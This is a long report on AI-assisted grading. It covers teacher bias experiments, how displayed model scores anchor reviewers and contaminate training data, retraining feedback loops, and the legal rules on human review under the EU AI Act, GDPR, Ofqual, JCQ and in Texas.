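Experiments on teachers mostly assign names at random. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes one by the education researcher David Quinn, with 1,549 American teachers. Each read a short piece about a weekend, in a child's handwriting and supposedly by a second-grade boy. For half the teachers, the boy's brother was called Dashawn, suggesting a Black family, and for the other half he was called Connor, suggesting a white one.

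The teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to judge the writing to be at grade level when they read the version with Dashawn. Quinn found no evidence of bias when the teachers used a rubric with specific criteria. The rubric may have left less room for assumptions about the child, although a small bias could still have gone undetected.

Alne, Reiling and Herstad (2025), in *Examining Bias in Teacher Evaluations of Students*, ran a more realistic test in Norway. They recruited 203 middle-school teachers to each grade a whole class's work in mathematics or Norwegian, planned as about 30 assignments per teacher. They randomly put Norwegian or foreign, male or female names on the assignments, and had a control group of teachers grade them without names. They found no statistically significant bias by name, ethnicity or gender, even among teachers whose attitudes on a separate test were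 less favorable to foreign or male names.

This experiment could have missed small biases. The original plan was for 3,000 grades, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. With twice as many grades, the detectable difference falls to roughly 0.09. In a 2012 experiment in India, which Alne and colleagues cite, Rema Hanna and Leigh Linden found that teachers scored exams with low-caste names 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. The Norwegian result therefore makes a large bias unlikely among those teachers, but does not rule out one as small as that found in India.

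The Norwegian teachers graded identical assignments quite differently from one another. An individual student's grade may depend more on which teacher grades the assignment than on the name on it.

### The registered trial of names and AI

No completed study in this literature shows what happens when a teacher sees both a student's name and an AI's advice. "Teacher Biases and AI", the trial with student names that Goulas and colleagues registered in January 2026, aims to find out. The plan is for 3,000 teachers to mark one real, handwritten student script each, with a randomly chosen name on it:

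| Help available to the teacher | Planned number of teachers |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Ordinary AI chatbot | 1,000 |
| AI assistant designed to be fair | 500 |
| AI assistant designed to be harsh | 500 |

Grades from the teachers without AI would show how much the name alone changes the grade. Grades from the other groups would show whether AI advice narrows or widens that gap. Suppose teachers mark one name 0.4 points lower and the assistant suggests the same score for both. If teachers give the suggestion half the weight (w = 0.5), the gap would shrink to 0.2. An assistant that grades harshly might widen the gap if teachers resist its advice more for some students than for others.

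The researchers planned to finish by 10 July 2026. The registration contains no results, and none appear to have been published as of early October.

Even a complete trial of this size could miss small effects. If each group is split evenly between two types of name, the 1,000 teachers without AI give a good chance of detecting a name gap of about 0.18 standard deviations. The fair assistant would have to change that gap by about 0.3 standard deviations for the trial to detect the change. The biases found in India were far smaller than either figure.

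### Tests that separate teacher bias from model bias

A school can separate the three situations in the opening table by testing teachers and model apart. Suppose that any bias comes from knowing which group a student belongs to. These are the results to expect:

| Test | Teachers mark B too low | Model marks B too high | Both mark B too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers grade identical answers with changed names, without seeing M | Lower scores for B names | No difference | Lower scores for B names |
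| Model grades identical answers with changed names | No difference | Higher scores for B names | Lower scores for B names |
| Teachers regrade real answers with identity hidden, without seeing M | B's scores rise | No change | B's scores rise |
| Markers who cannot see identity set reference scores | F too low for B | M too high for B | M and F both too low for B |

Changing names is easy when the model does the grading. The school can submit the same 200 answers several times under different names and average the results to reduce random variation between runs. It should also include a version with no name. If the grading software never sends names to the model, a name cannot affect M, and the school should test differences in writing style instead.

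Running the same test on teachers takes more people, because each teacher should see only one version of an answer. A teacher who saw the same answer twice would probably recognize it the second time. An experiment like Quinn's needs hundreds of teachers, and only a large school district or an exam board could recruit that many.

Regrading with students' identities hidden can be done with real answers and fewer teachers. Suppose group B's scores rise by 0.5 points when another teacher grades without names, and group A's rise by 0.1. The new teacher may be slightly more generous to everyone, so the estimated effect of identity is the difference, 0.4. Handwriting or a mention of a family holiday can also reveal who wrote an answer, so the school needs to remove more than the name. Typing out the answers hides the handwriting.

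Hiding students' identities does not reveal a bias against the way a group writes. If a teacher and a model both take marks off a correct science answer for informal English, they will do so with or without a name. Reference scores can reveal this bias, provided the expert markers agree beforehand which features of language the rubric is meant to reward. If the experts share the teachers' dislike of informal English, their scores will not reveal the bias either. It may help to have some experts grade the same answers rewritten in standard English and compare those scores with the scores for the originals.

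A school could also use the statistical method from Dubois and colleagues and add a term to the regression for each combination of grader and student group. These terms estimate whether the model's gap between groups is wider than the teachers', and how uncertain that estimate is. Without reference scores, though, the method can't show which gap is right.

### What a school can learn from small groups

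Most classes are too small for group averages to show much about bias. Suppose teachers' changes to M have a standard deviation of one point. In a class of 30 split evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.7 points either way, so a bias of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If only three students belong to B, the margin is about 1.2 points. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.4 points takes around 100 students in each group.

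Combining classes gives larger samples but can make a strict teacher look biased. If she lowers everyone's scores by half a point and teaches most of group B, the combined log will show larger average reductions for group B even though she treats both groups alike. The school should compare students within each teacher's classes first and then average those differences. It should also expect some false alarms. If it checks ten unrelated differences at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even when no bias exists.

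Comparing groups can still reveal large or specific problems. Suppose teachers override the model on "uses correct terminology" for 20 of 50 English learners but only 5 of 50 other students. That difference is too large to put down to chance. Someone can read the 25 overridden answers with names removed and decide whether the model was too strict about wording or the teachers were too lenient. They should also read some of the accepted answers, in case teacher and model made the same mistake. The school shouldn't use the overrides to retrain the model until it has done this, because retraining could build the teachers' bias into the model.

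## What happens when teacher clicks are treated as correct answers

After a year with a grading tool, a school has thousands of final grades in its log, which it might treat as correct answers. If it reports the share of accepted scores as the model's accuracy, it assumes that teachers would have changed any wrong score. If it chooses between two models or prompts by which one comes closer to the final grades, it also assumes that teachers would have entered the same grades whichever scores they had been shown. If the school's vendor trains a model on the final grades, it assumes that each one is the score similar answers should get in future. When a tired teacher fails to correct a 2 for an answer that describes evaporation without naming it, the trained model may then give a 2 to every student who does the same.

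An acceptance often shows only that the teacher found a draft adequate. The teaching assistants in the Michigan trial rarely asked the software for a second draft of a comment because, as they told Lu and colleagues, the first was usually "good enough". A model trained on those comments would learn to write comments that busy teaching assistants tolerate, which may not be the ones that help students most.

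### How a better model can get a lower score

In the earlier comparison of override rates, School B's model was wrong on 200 of 1,000 answers, and teachers changed only 50 scores. If the school counts every acceptance as correct, the model's measured accuracy is 95%, which is 100% minus the override rate.

Now suppose that each school tests a perfect model on the same answers, using the old final grades as the answer key:

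| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, against reference scores | 96% | 80% |
| Current model, against final grades | 95% | 95% |
| Perfect model, against final grades | 98.2% | 83% |

School B's final grades include 170 wrong ones, so a perfect model matches only 830 of the 1,000. The school would conclude that the perfect model is 12 percentage points worse than its current model. At School A, where teachers caught most of the errors, the perfect model scores higher than the current one.

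The difference between the schools depends only on h, the share of wrong scores that teachers override. If teachers who change a wrong score enter the right one, the current model disagrees with the final grades on a share e × h + (1 − e) × f of the answers, and a perfect model disagrees on e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f. The last term is the same in both, so the perfect model looks better only if h is above one half. In the Michigan trial, the assistants caught at most somewhere between half and three-quarters of the model's errors, so a perfect model might not have ranked first even against their log.

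A realistic new model would also make errors. If it made 100 errors on School B's answers, half as many as the current model, it would match between 73% and 93% of the final grades, depending on which answers it got wrong. It would always score lower than the current model, and would come closest by repeating mistakes that the teachers had already accepted.

A fairer test runs both models at once and randomly assigns each student answer to one of them, so that teachers see the new model's scores as well. This removes the old model's advantage, but anchoring still inflates both agreement rates, and the model with the more persuasive explanations may win.

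### Labels made with a model's suggestions on screen

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this kind of contamination can raise a model's apparent performance. Paid online workers labelled 200 quotes from community conversations, many of them about Covid vaccines in New York. Each quote could have several of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the quote, and others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text or already highlighted in the form.

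The workers' majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when the workers saw no suggestions and 81 to 87% when they did. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama, an open model from Meta, its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

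The increase was largest for the labels on which people and the model had disagreed most. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support" but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of a post-pandemic future. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. Workers without suggestions found four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, while workers with suggestions found 19.

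Having several reviewers didn't solve the problem. Without suggestions, the five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 38% when the form already highlighted them. A school that treated unanimous agreement as proof of a correct score would be counting the model's influence five times. The highlighted form resembles grading software that fills in the rubric before the teacher starts.

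Teachers may resist suggestions better than these workers did. The task was subjective, the workers had no special knowledge of it, and they often disagreed with one another even without a model. Some suggestions may also have helped workers find labels they had missed, in which case part of the rise in F1 is a real improvement in the answer key. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a researcher would have to show this before relying on the assisted labels. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time, but the workers became more confident in their answers.

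A related problem arises when the model and the answer key share a source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI's help. The AI was trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays, so students could be marked correct for copying its mistakes and wrong for noticing them.

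The students' accuracy against the collection's labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. The researchers also had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images without seeing the labels or the AI's predictions. On the 27 images that this panel could classify, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The evidence that the original labels exaggerated the benefit is fairly weak, because the panel classified only 27 images and its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases. But a school can easily create the same problem by judging its teachers against final grades, because a teacher who catches an error that her colleagues accept will then look like the least accurate of them.

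### Retraining on final grades

Suppose a model is one point too generous on every answer, and the teachers who review its scores would be fair on their own. They give the displayed score a weight w of 0.7 in the formula for anchoring, F = H + w(M − H). Their final grades are then 0.7 points too high. If the vendor retrains the model to reproduce those grades, the new version is also 0.7 points too generous, and the teachers review its scores in turn:

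| | Model too generous by (M − H) | Final grades too high by (F − H) | Gap in the log (M − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After one retraining | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| After two | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| After three | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Each retraining shrinks the bias by 30%, so it takes seven to get below a tenth of a point. Training on the teachers' unaided scores would have removed the bias in a single retraining. The problem also looks minor from the start, because the gap in the log is only 0.3 points when the model is a full point too generous.

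Real retraining could easily reduce the bias less than this. Teachers who see the gap shrinking may start to trust the model more. If w rises to 0.8 in the second round and 0.9 in the third, the bias after three retrainings is 0.50 instead of 0.34. And if teachers ignore any difference smaller than half a point, they never correct a model that grades every answer 0.4 points too high, so retraining doesn't reduce its bias.

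The loop also moves the model toward the teachers' errors. Suppose the model starts out fair, but teachers grading on their own would mark one group of students 0.4 points too low. After one retraining, the model marks that group 0.12 points too low, and after two, 0.20 points too low. The teachers and the model will disagree less each year while the final grades become more unfair.

The bias shrinks most slowly when the training data include scores that nobody reviewed. If the school accepts 80% of the model's scores without review, and teachers give the model's score a weight of 0.7 when they grade the rest, its average weight is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.94. The one-point bias then takes about eleven retrainings to fall to half a point.

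*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies a similar process, in which each round of training adds some examples labelled by people and others labelled by the latest version of the model. In its experiments, retraining made the models both more accurate and more biased. A vendor may therefore be right to report better accuracy after each update, even if its model treats some students worse than before.

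### Answers without a teacher's grade

When a school sends only some answers to a teacher, the log has no human judgement on the rest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the medical version, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Doctors tend to order that test for patients who already look ill, so results from tested patients can misrepresent how well a quicker test works on everyone.

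Teachers usually see only the answers on which the model is least confident, so the log contains many corrections to its low-confidence mistakes and none to its high-confidence ones. A model trained on these corrections has to predict how teachers would have graded the answers they didn't see. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these predictions may be wrong and that nobody can check their accuracy from the log.

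Raikote and colleagues built a system that retrains on teachers' corrections to low-confidence answers. After each round, it also readjusts its stated confidence to match its accuracy on the answers it accepted. This works in their simulation because the data include a correct grade for every answer. In a live course, no teacher would have graded the accepted answers, and if the system treated its own grades as correct, its measured accuracy on them would always be 100%.

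The evidence that the corrections improve grading is also weaker than it looks. On the data mining course, kappa on accepted answers rose from 0.46 to 0.88 after one round of retraining. But the system had accepted 97.7% of the 130 answers in the first round, so teachers would have corrected only about three. In the next round it accepted 35%, and some of the improvement may have come from leaving more of the difficult answers to teachers.

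A school can correct for selective review if it knows each answer's chance of being reviewed. Take the earlier example in which a teacher reviewed 200 routed answers and found 40 errors, then audited 80 of the other 800 at random and found 4. Treating all 280 alike gives an error rate of 15.7%. But each audited answer had only a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it should count ten times:

(40 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 1,000 = 8%

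The same weights can be used in training, so that the corrections to hesitant answers don't dominate. But the weights also make each audited answer very influential, so one mistake by the auditor changes the estimated error rate by a percentage point.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out when estimates from selected cases are valid. Every kind of answer needs some chance of review, and the recorded information has to explain why some answers were reviewed and others weren't. Random audits meet both conditions. Weighting can't correct the estimates if teachers opened extra answers because they were worried about a particular student and didn't record that concern.

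Teachers who review more grades also have more influence on the trained model. Suppose ten teachers supply 2,000 grades for training, with 1,100 from one teacher and 100 from each of the others. If that one teacher marks half a point lower than her colleagues, she lowers the average by 0.28 points, compared with 0.05 if every teacher counted equally. Training only on edits would make the imbalance worse. On Tutoria, about half of the teachers never edited a draft comment, so training on edits would exclude them entirely. Weighting every teacher equally would limit the influence of frequent reviewers, but the model would then depend heavily on a few grades from people who rarely use the tool.

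### When a low override rate becomes the goal

A low override rate looks good in a vendor's advertising and reassures a school that it bought the right product. The vendor or the school can lower the rate without improving the grading, by discouraging teachers from acting on small disagreements. The vendor can put the accept button on the first screen and the score field behind a menu, or require a written reason for every change. The school can circulate a list of teachers ranked by override rate.

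Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how extra work affects people's checking of AI output. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI from tables in company reports. To reject a figure, half only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type corrections marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more errors.

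But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. So making overrides harder doesn't necessarily make grades worse, and it may help where teachers often change scores that were right. But it changes the override rate for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Anyone who compares rates before and after a redesign needs to know how the redesign changed the process of overriding a grade.

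Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which they could spot only if they understood the rules. An answer key made from their clicks would therefore be least reliable for the items that required the most judgement. A teacher may similarly notice a score that doesn't add up but miss one based on a misreading of the rubric.

Vendors could instead make accepting a grade take the extra work. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to write a reason before accepting an AI's writing suggestions. They still accepted the sound suggestions as often as before and became more selective about the flawed ones. Half of the suggestions had deliberate flaws, far more than a current model would normally produce, and the effect may have come from spending more time rather than from giving a reason. Still, the result suggests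 that a small extra step before accepting may improve the log rather than just shrink it.

### How grading systems learn from teachers

The simplest way to teach a model a teacher's standards is to put some of her graded answers in the prompt. When Raikote and colleagues gave a small Llama model five examples, its kappa on the data mining answers rose from 0.29 to 0.60. Retraining it on thousands of graded answers raised kappa to 0.68, but its grades were then 1.87 points too high on average, on scales of 5 to 10 points, so they rejected it and used another model.

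Retraining on good grades can work very well. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from two computer science exams. The models then agreed with the two human graders at least as well as a human grader did. They also became much less sensitive to prompt wording. Before training, a short instruction to grade strictly had made 14 of 17 open models nearly useless. The training grades came from people marking exams, so the result supports collecting more such grades. It gives weaker support to training on provisional scores that teachers merely accepted.

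Other systems change the rubric instead of the model. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes GradeHITL, in which the model asks a grading expert questions about the rubric and uses the answers to rewrite it. For the puddle question, it might ask whether "fly off the top into the air" earns the evaporation point. One reply from the science teacher would settle this for all thirty students. If the software only recorded her clicks, she would have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly, and the software would still have to infer what her corrections had in common.

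GradeHITL learns which exchanges to keep, because some questions the model generates aren't useful. Even when exchanges were picked at random, its accuracy across six test questions ranged from 72% to 89%, and its quadratic weighted kappa from 0.50 to 0.87. The researchers report that learned selection gave better results than both random selection and existing methods. They compared the system's grades with labels from two experts, whose disagreements were settled by a third.

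Asking the expert about the rubric also avoids some of the anchoring, because she explains a rule without seeing a score. A leading question could still influence her. For example, she may answer "Should I deduct a point for not naming evaporation?" differently from "What does a student need to write for this point?"

Sapkota and Murshed describe a similar system, Grade-Like-a-Human, which refines the rubric using real student answers, stores earlier decisions to keep grading consistent, and audits the scores afterwards. Both systems improve the rubric during marking, as experienced examiners do.

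### What clicks are good for

Blind grades are expensive, while a busy grading tool produces clicks as a by-product. *What three million graded submissions taught us about trust*, a post by the American education company Agilix, describes a tool in which a teacher approves everything before it reaches a student. Grading three million answers blind, at half a minute each, would take 25,000 hours. No school or vendor will pay for that, and throwing the clicks away would be wasteful.

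Overrides are the most useful part of the log. Under the formula for anchoring, seeing a proposed score shrinks a teacher's disagreement with it but never reverses it. A teacher who raises a 5 to a 9 would have given at least a 9 without seeing the 5. An override is therefore good evidence of whether she thought the score was too low or too high, and its size is the minimum by which she disagreed. When a teacher makes a large change and gives a reason, such as "the second page is missing from the scan", the school can use it to find other answers with the same fault.

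A sudden rise in overrides on one question is also worth investigating, and a school can use overrides to choose which answers to send to expert markers first. Overrides are less suitable as correct answers. Even at School A, where the teachers were attentive, 14 of the 50 overrides replaced a right score with a wrong one.

### Safeguards for reused grades

The easiest safeguard is to record where each grade came from. The log should include which model proposed the score, whether the teacher saw it before entering her own, and why she reviewed the answer (the software routed it to her, it was part of a random audit, or a student complained). Without this information, later analysts cannot tell which scores teachers gave without seeing the model's. The X-ray study kept a fuller record for every image shown with AI help: the student's first diagnosis and confidence, the AI's prediction, and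 the student's diagnosis and confidence afterwards.

Schools that normally show the score first can still collect some unaided scores by hiding M on a random 5% of answers, or 500 out of 10,000. If seeing the score saves about seven seconds per answer, as the Brussels trial suggests, hiding it on 500 answers adds about an hour of grading. These 500 scores are enough to measure the one-point bias in the retraining example to within about 0.1 points, if the differences between teacher and model have a standard deviation of one point. The vendor could then correct the bias directly instead of waiting for it to fade over seven retrainings. Just mixing the 500 unaided scores into the training data would hardly help, because the other 9,500 would outweigh them.

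To choose between models, a school needs a separate test set that teachers have graded blind. If School B's current model is right 80% of the time and a new one is right 90% of the time, a test on 200 answers would measure the difference with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the school would probably identify the better model. Grading the set would take less than two hours. Nobody should use these answers for training or as examples in a prompt. If the school tries dozens of prompts on them, it should check the best one on a second set, because the best of many results is usually partly luck.

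Experts should also settle a sample of the grades used for training, including some that teachers accepted. They need to be able to say that the rubric allows more than one score. The panel in the X-ray study placed 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful category between healthy and arthritic. Forcing those images into one category or the other changed some of the study's conclusions about whether students relied on the AI too much. In a grading test set, a model could get credit for either score on an answer that experts consider doubtful, or the school could report those answers separately.

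A vendor may want to use a second language model as the checker, since it is much cheaper than a panel of experts, but the vendor has to hide the first score from that model too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave models information about an earlier judgement, including its score, before asking for their own. On a set of business data with human labels, the models failed to make 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made. They also changed about 10% of their correct judgements to the wrong label they had been shown.

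## What laws and exam bodies require of human review

So far, this report has described hiding scores, auditing at random and planting errors as optional for schools. The review a school is required to do depends on where it is and how much the grade matters. Some rules only require a teacher to click "accept", but others clearly require more.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, and its education entry includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level. Software that proposes a score for a student's work fits that description.

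The Act exempts listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work. There is evidence that displayed scores pull teachers toward them, so a vendor would find it hard to defend the argument that a provisional score is just a draft. An example in the Act's preamble of grading software that can qualify for the exemption is a system that checks a teacher's marks after she has finished and flags any that depart from her usual pattern. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

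The classification depends on the use the maker intends for the system. If a school adopts a general chatbot for grading, the school itself may count as the provider under the Act and have duties that normally fall on a software company.

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review lists education among the "stand-alone" uses, which now have until 2 December 2027, so that deadline applies to grading software. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay gives time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place.

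Tools already on the market by December 2027 come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model with a new one is arguably such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

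None of this requires a teacher to check every score or click to accept it, and clicking alone is not enough to comply. A school could comply by having a well-designed screen and a trained teacher who can override any score, even if she accepts most scores unread. The wording on automation bias is also weak, since an on-screen warning might make teachers aware of the problem without changing any grades. The Act is much stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

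### When a person's part in a decision counts

European data protection law already applies to grading. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An exam that decides whether a student graduates probably has such effects, while a practice quiz is unlikely to. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorized by law.

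European data protection authorities explained in 2018 guidelines when human involvement is real enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who routinely applies the computer's output without any influence on the result doesn't count. The authorities also tell organizations to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

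A teacher who reads an answer, thinks the proposed score of 2 is fair and accepts it would meet this standard. A teacher who accepts thirty scores without opening the answers would not, though the log may show the same status for both. In a dispute, timestamps could help the first teacher's school and would probably defeat the case of the second teacher's school.

Two rulings show how courts have approached similar cases:

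- In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their part was much more than symbolic.
- Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when deciding on loans. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

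The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, and it is unclear how far it extends to grading. If it does apply, a grading company's provisional score could count as the decision, even if a teacher later approves it with a click. An override rate close to zero could then support a student's claim that her teacher had simply followed the software, though it wouldn't prove the claim.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does, but people can still contest significant ones and ask for a human to intervene.

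### Exams and coursework in England

For public qualifications in England, the stricter limits come from the exams regulator, Ofqual. In September 2023 it told the exam boards that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work, because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions and it was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody could explain (Ofqual, 2024). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* cites the definition behind the rule, which describes an assessor as a person who marks, or reviews marking, by using criteria to judge what a student has achieved. A teacher who reviews a model's scores might therefore be an assessor, but only if she applies the criteria herself.

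Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 without changing this position. Its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same". In a speech that month, Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said that AI was not as good at marking as people might think (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

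The 2024 policy prohibits using AI as the "sole" marker, but Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, says that using it as the "sole or primary" marker would not comply. If a model proposes every mark and a person changes 3% of them, the model is not the sole marker, but many people would call it the primary one. Williamson does not say how much human involvement is enough.

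The question is less pressing for written GCSE and A-level exams because examiners hired by the exam boards mark all of them, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Boards have looked at using AI to check those examiners. Tes (2024) reported that AQA, the largest board in England, planned to compare AI marks with those of senior markers and use the method to find examiners whose marking was inaccurate. The examiner marks first, so the board still has a score she gave without AI help.

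Teachers do much of the marking for coursework. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main UK exam boards, lets schools use AI to help with marking once they have considered data privacy. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) requires a human assessor to review the work "in its entirety" and decide what mark it deserves, whatever the AI's result.

This is the clearest demand on the reviewer in any of these rules. A teacher may click "accept" after reading the whole piece and deciding that the proposed mark is right, but she may not accept a class's marks in bulk or read only the answers on which the model's confidence seems low. The rule doesn't require the software to hide its score until she has decided, so the score can still influence a teacher who follows the rule carefully. It also doesn't require a record of how she reached her mark, although JCQ does want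 clear records when a student's own use of AI affects the result.

The coursework rule became controversial in November 2026. HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called the rule preposterous. He objected that teachers had no training for this and could use any chatbot, and that there was no evidence that general chatbots mark fairly. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. The written rule says only "sole", so adding "primary" would be useful. HeadTopics describes the guidance as new, but the permission was already in the April 2025 document.

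### How Texas combines a scoring engine with human readers

On Texas state tests, a computer program first scores short written answers and essays, and the Texas Education Agency then sends at least 25% of them to people for review, so a person does not have to approve every score. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the agency developed the program, which is not a chatbot, from 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring.

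An answer goes to a person if the program's confidence in its score is low or the type of response is unfamiliar to it, for example because the answer contains a lot of slang or another language. The agency also compares the program's scores with people's scores on a random sample of answers. The random sample matters because difficult answers may be overrepresented among the others that people review.

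Human scorers in Texas don't see the program's score, so they never click to accept it, and the agency can use the scores they give to monitor the program during the scoring period. But for up to three-quarters of the answers, no person needs to look at the score before the student receives it.

Cost was a major reason for this arrangement. A redesign of the tests added many more written questions, and scoring them all by hand would have cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The Texas Tribune reported that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

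Dallas schools later had thousands of tests rescored, and about a third of the scores went up. This shows the value of letting schools challenge scores after the routine checks are over. The share of all the program's scores that were too low may be smaller than a third, because a district has good reason to choose the tests whose scores it doubts most.

The state also corrected scores in 11 districts in 2026, which raised the official ratings of nine campuses and five districts (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Content experts found the problem in an annual review of questions on which students type a number, a word or a phrase. The automated program had not scored any of the affected answers, so a review limited to its output would have missed the problem.

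### The 2025 scoring error in Massachusetts

A teacher with no formal part in reviewing the scores discovered the best-known error in AI scoring of state tests. In mid-July 2025 the teacher, from Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed odd results on the MCAS, the state's school tests. According to Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a district official then reread three essays. Two seemed to be off by one or two points. The third had received 0 out of 7, and the official gave it a 6.

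The state had sent preliminary results to districts so that they could report problems before the scores became final. Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others. The state blamed a temporary technical fault and said it had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. It also said the fault had affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district, and the number of students would be the same or slightly lower if some wrote more than one of these essays.

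The official seems to have checked far more than three essays herself. ClassCloud, an education company, says in its newsletter that she read nearly 1,000 and found unjustified deductions, including some for quoting a passage without quotation marks.

People were already checking some of the AI's scores, 10% of them according to Kang's *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*. If those essays had been a random sample of all 750,000, they would have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores. Even if people had disagreed with the AI on all 140, overall agreement would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. A monthly agreement figure would barely show that drop, but somebody who read every essay with a gap of six points could have found the fault quickly.

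The Lowell teacher could compare a score with what she knew of the child's writing. To do the same, districts need the essays as well as the scores, and enough time to read them. Like student complaints, this kind of check is better at catching scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

### Evidence that reviewers catch errors

The rules set different duties for reviewers, but none requires a school to measure how many wrong AI scores its reviewers catch.

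| Rule | What people must do | Is an acceptance click enough? | What the organization must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the power to override it | No click required for each score | That the system's accuracy is appropriate and that competent people oversee it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Only after a real check | How far people were involved |
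| Ofqual's marking rule | Use human judgement in marking | Unclear if AI proposes every mark | That AI is not the sole marker |
| JCQ's coursework rule | Review all the work and decide the mark | Only after reading everything | No measure of errors caught |
| Texas scoring process | Score at least a quarter of the answers | Clicks not used | How well the program agrees with people |

Texas comes closest to testing whether the scores are right, but its figures describe the program, not a reviewer who has seen its score. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and future technical standards could define this by how many errors reviewers catch. For now, a school could meet the Act's accuracy requirements with figures for the model alone.

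Regulators have several reasons for not prescribing a method. Article 14 covers hiring software and border control as well as grading, so it ties oversight measures to the system's risks and the setting where it is used. Ofqual oversees about 240 awarding organizations and says it wants to stay open to new methods that comply with its rules. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says that marking mathematics and marking English require quite different things of an AI, so evidence from one exam may not apply to another. Williamson also notes that human review can easily cancel out the time the AI saves.

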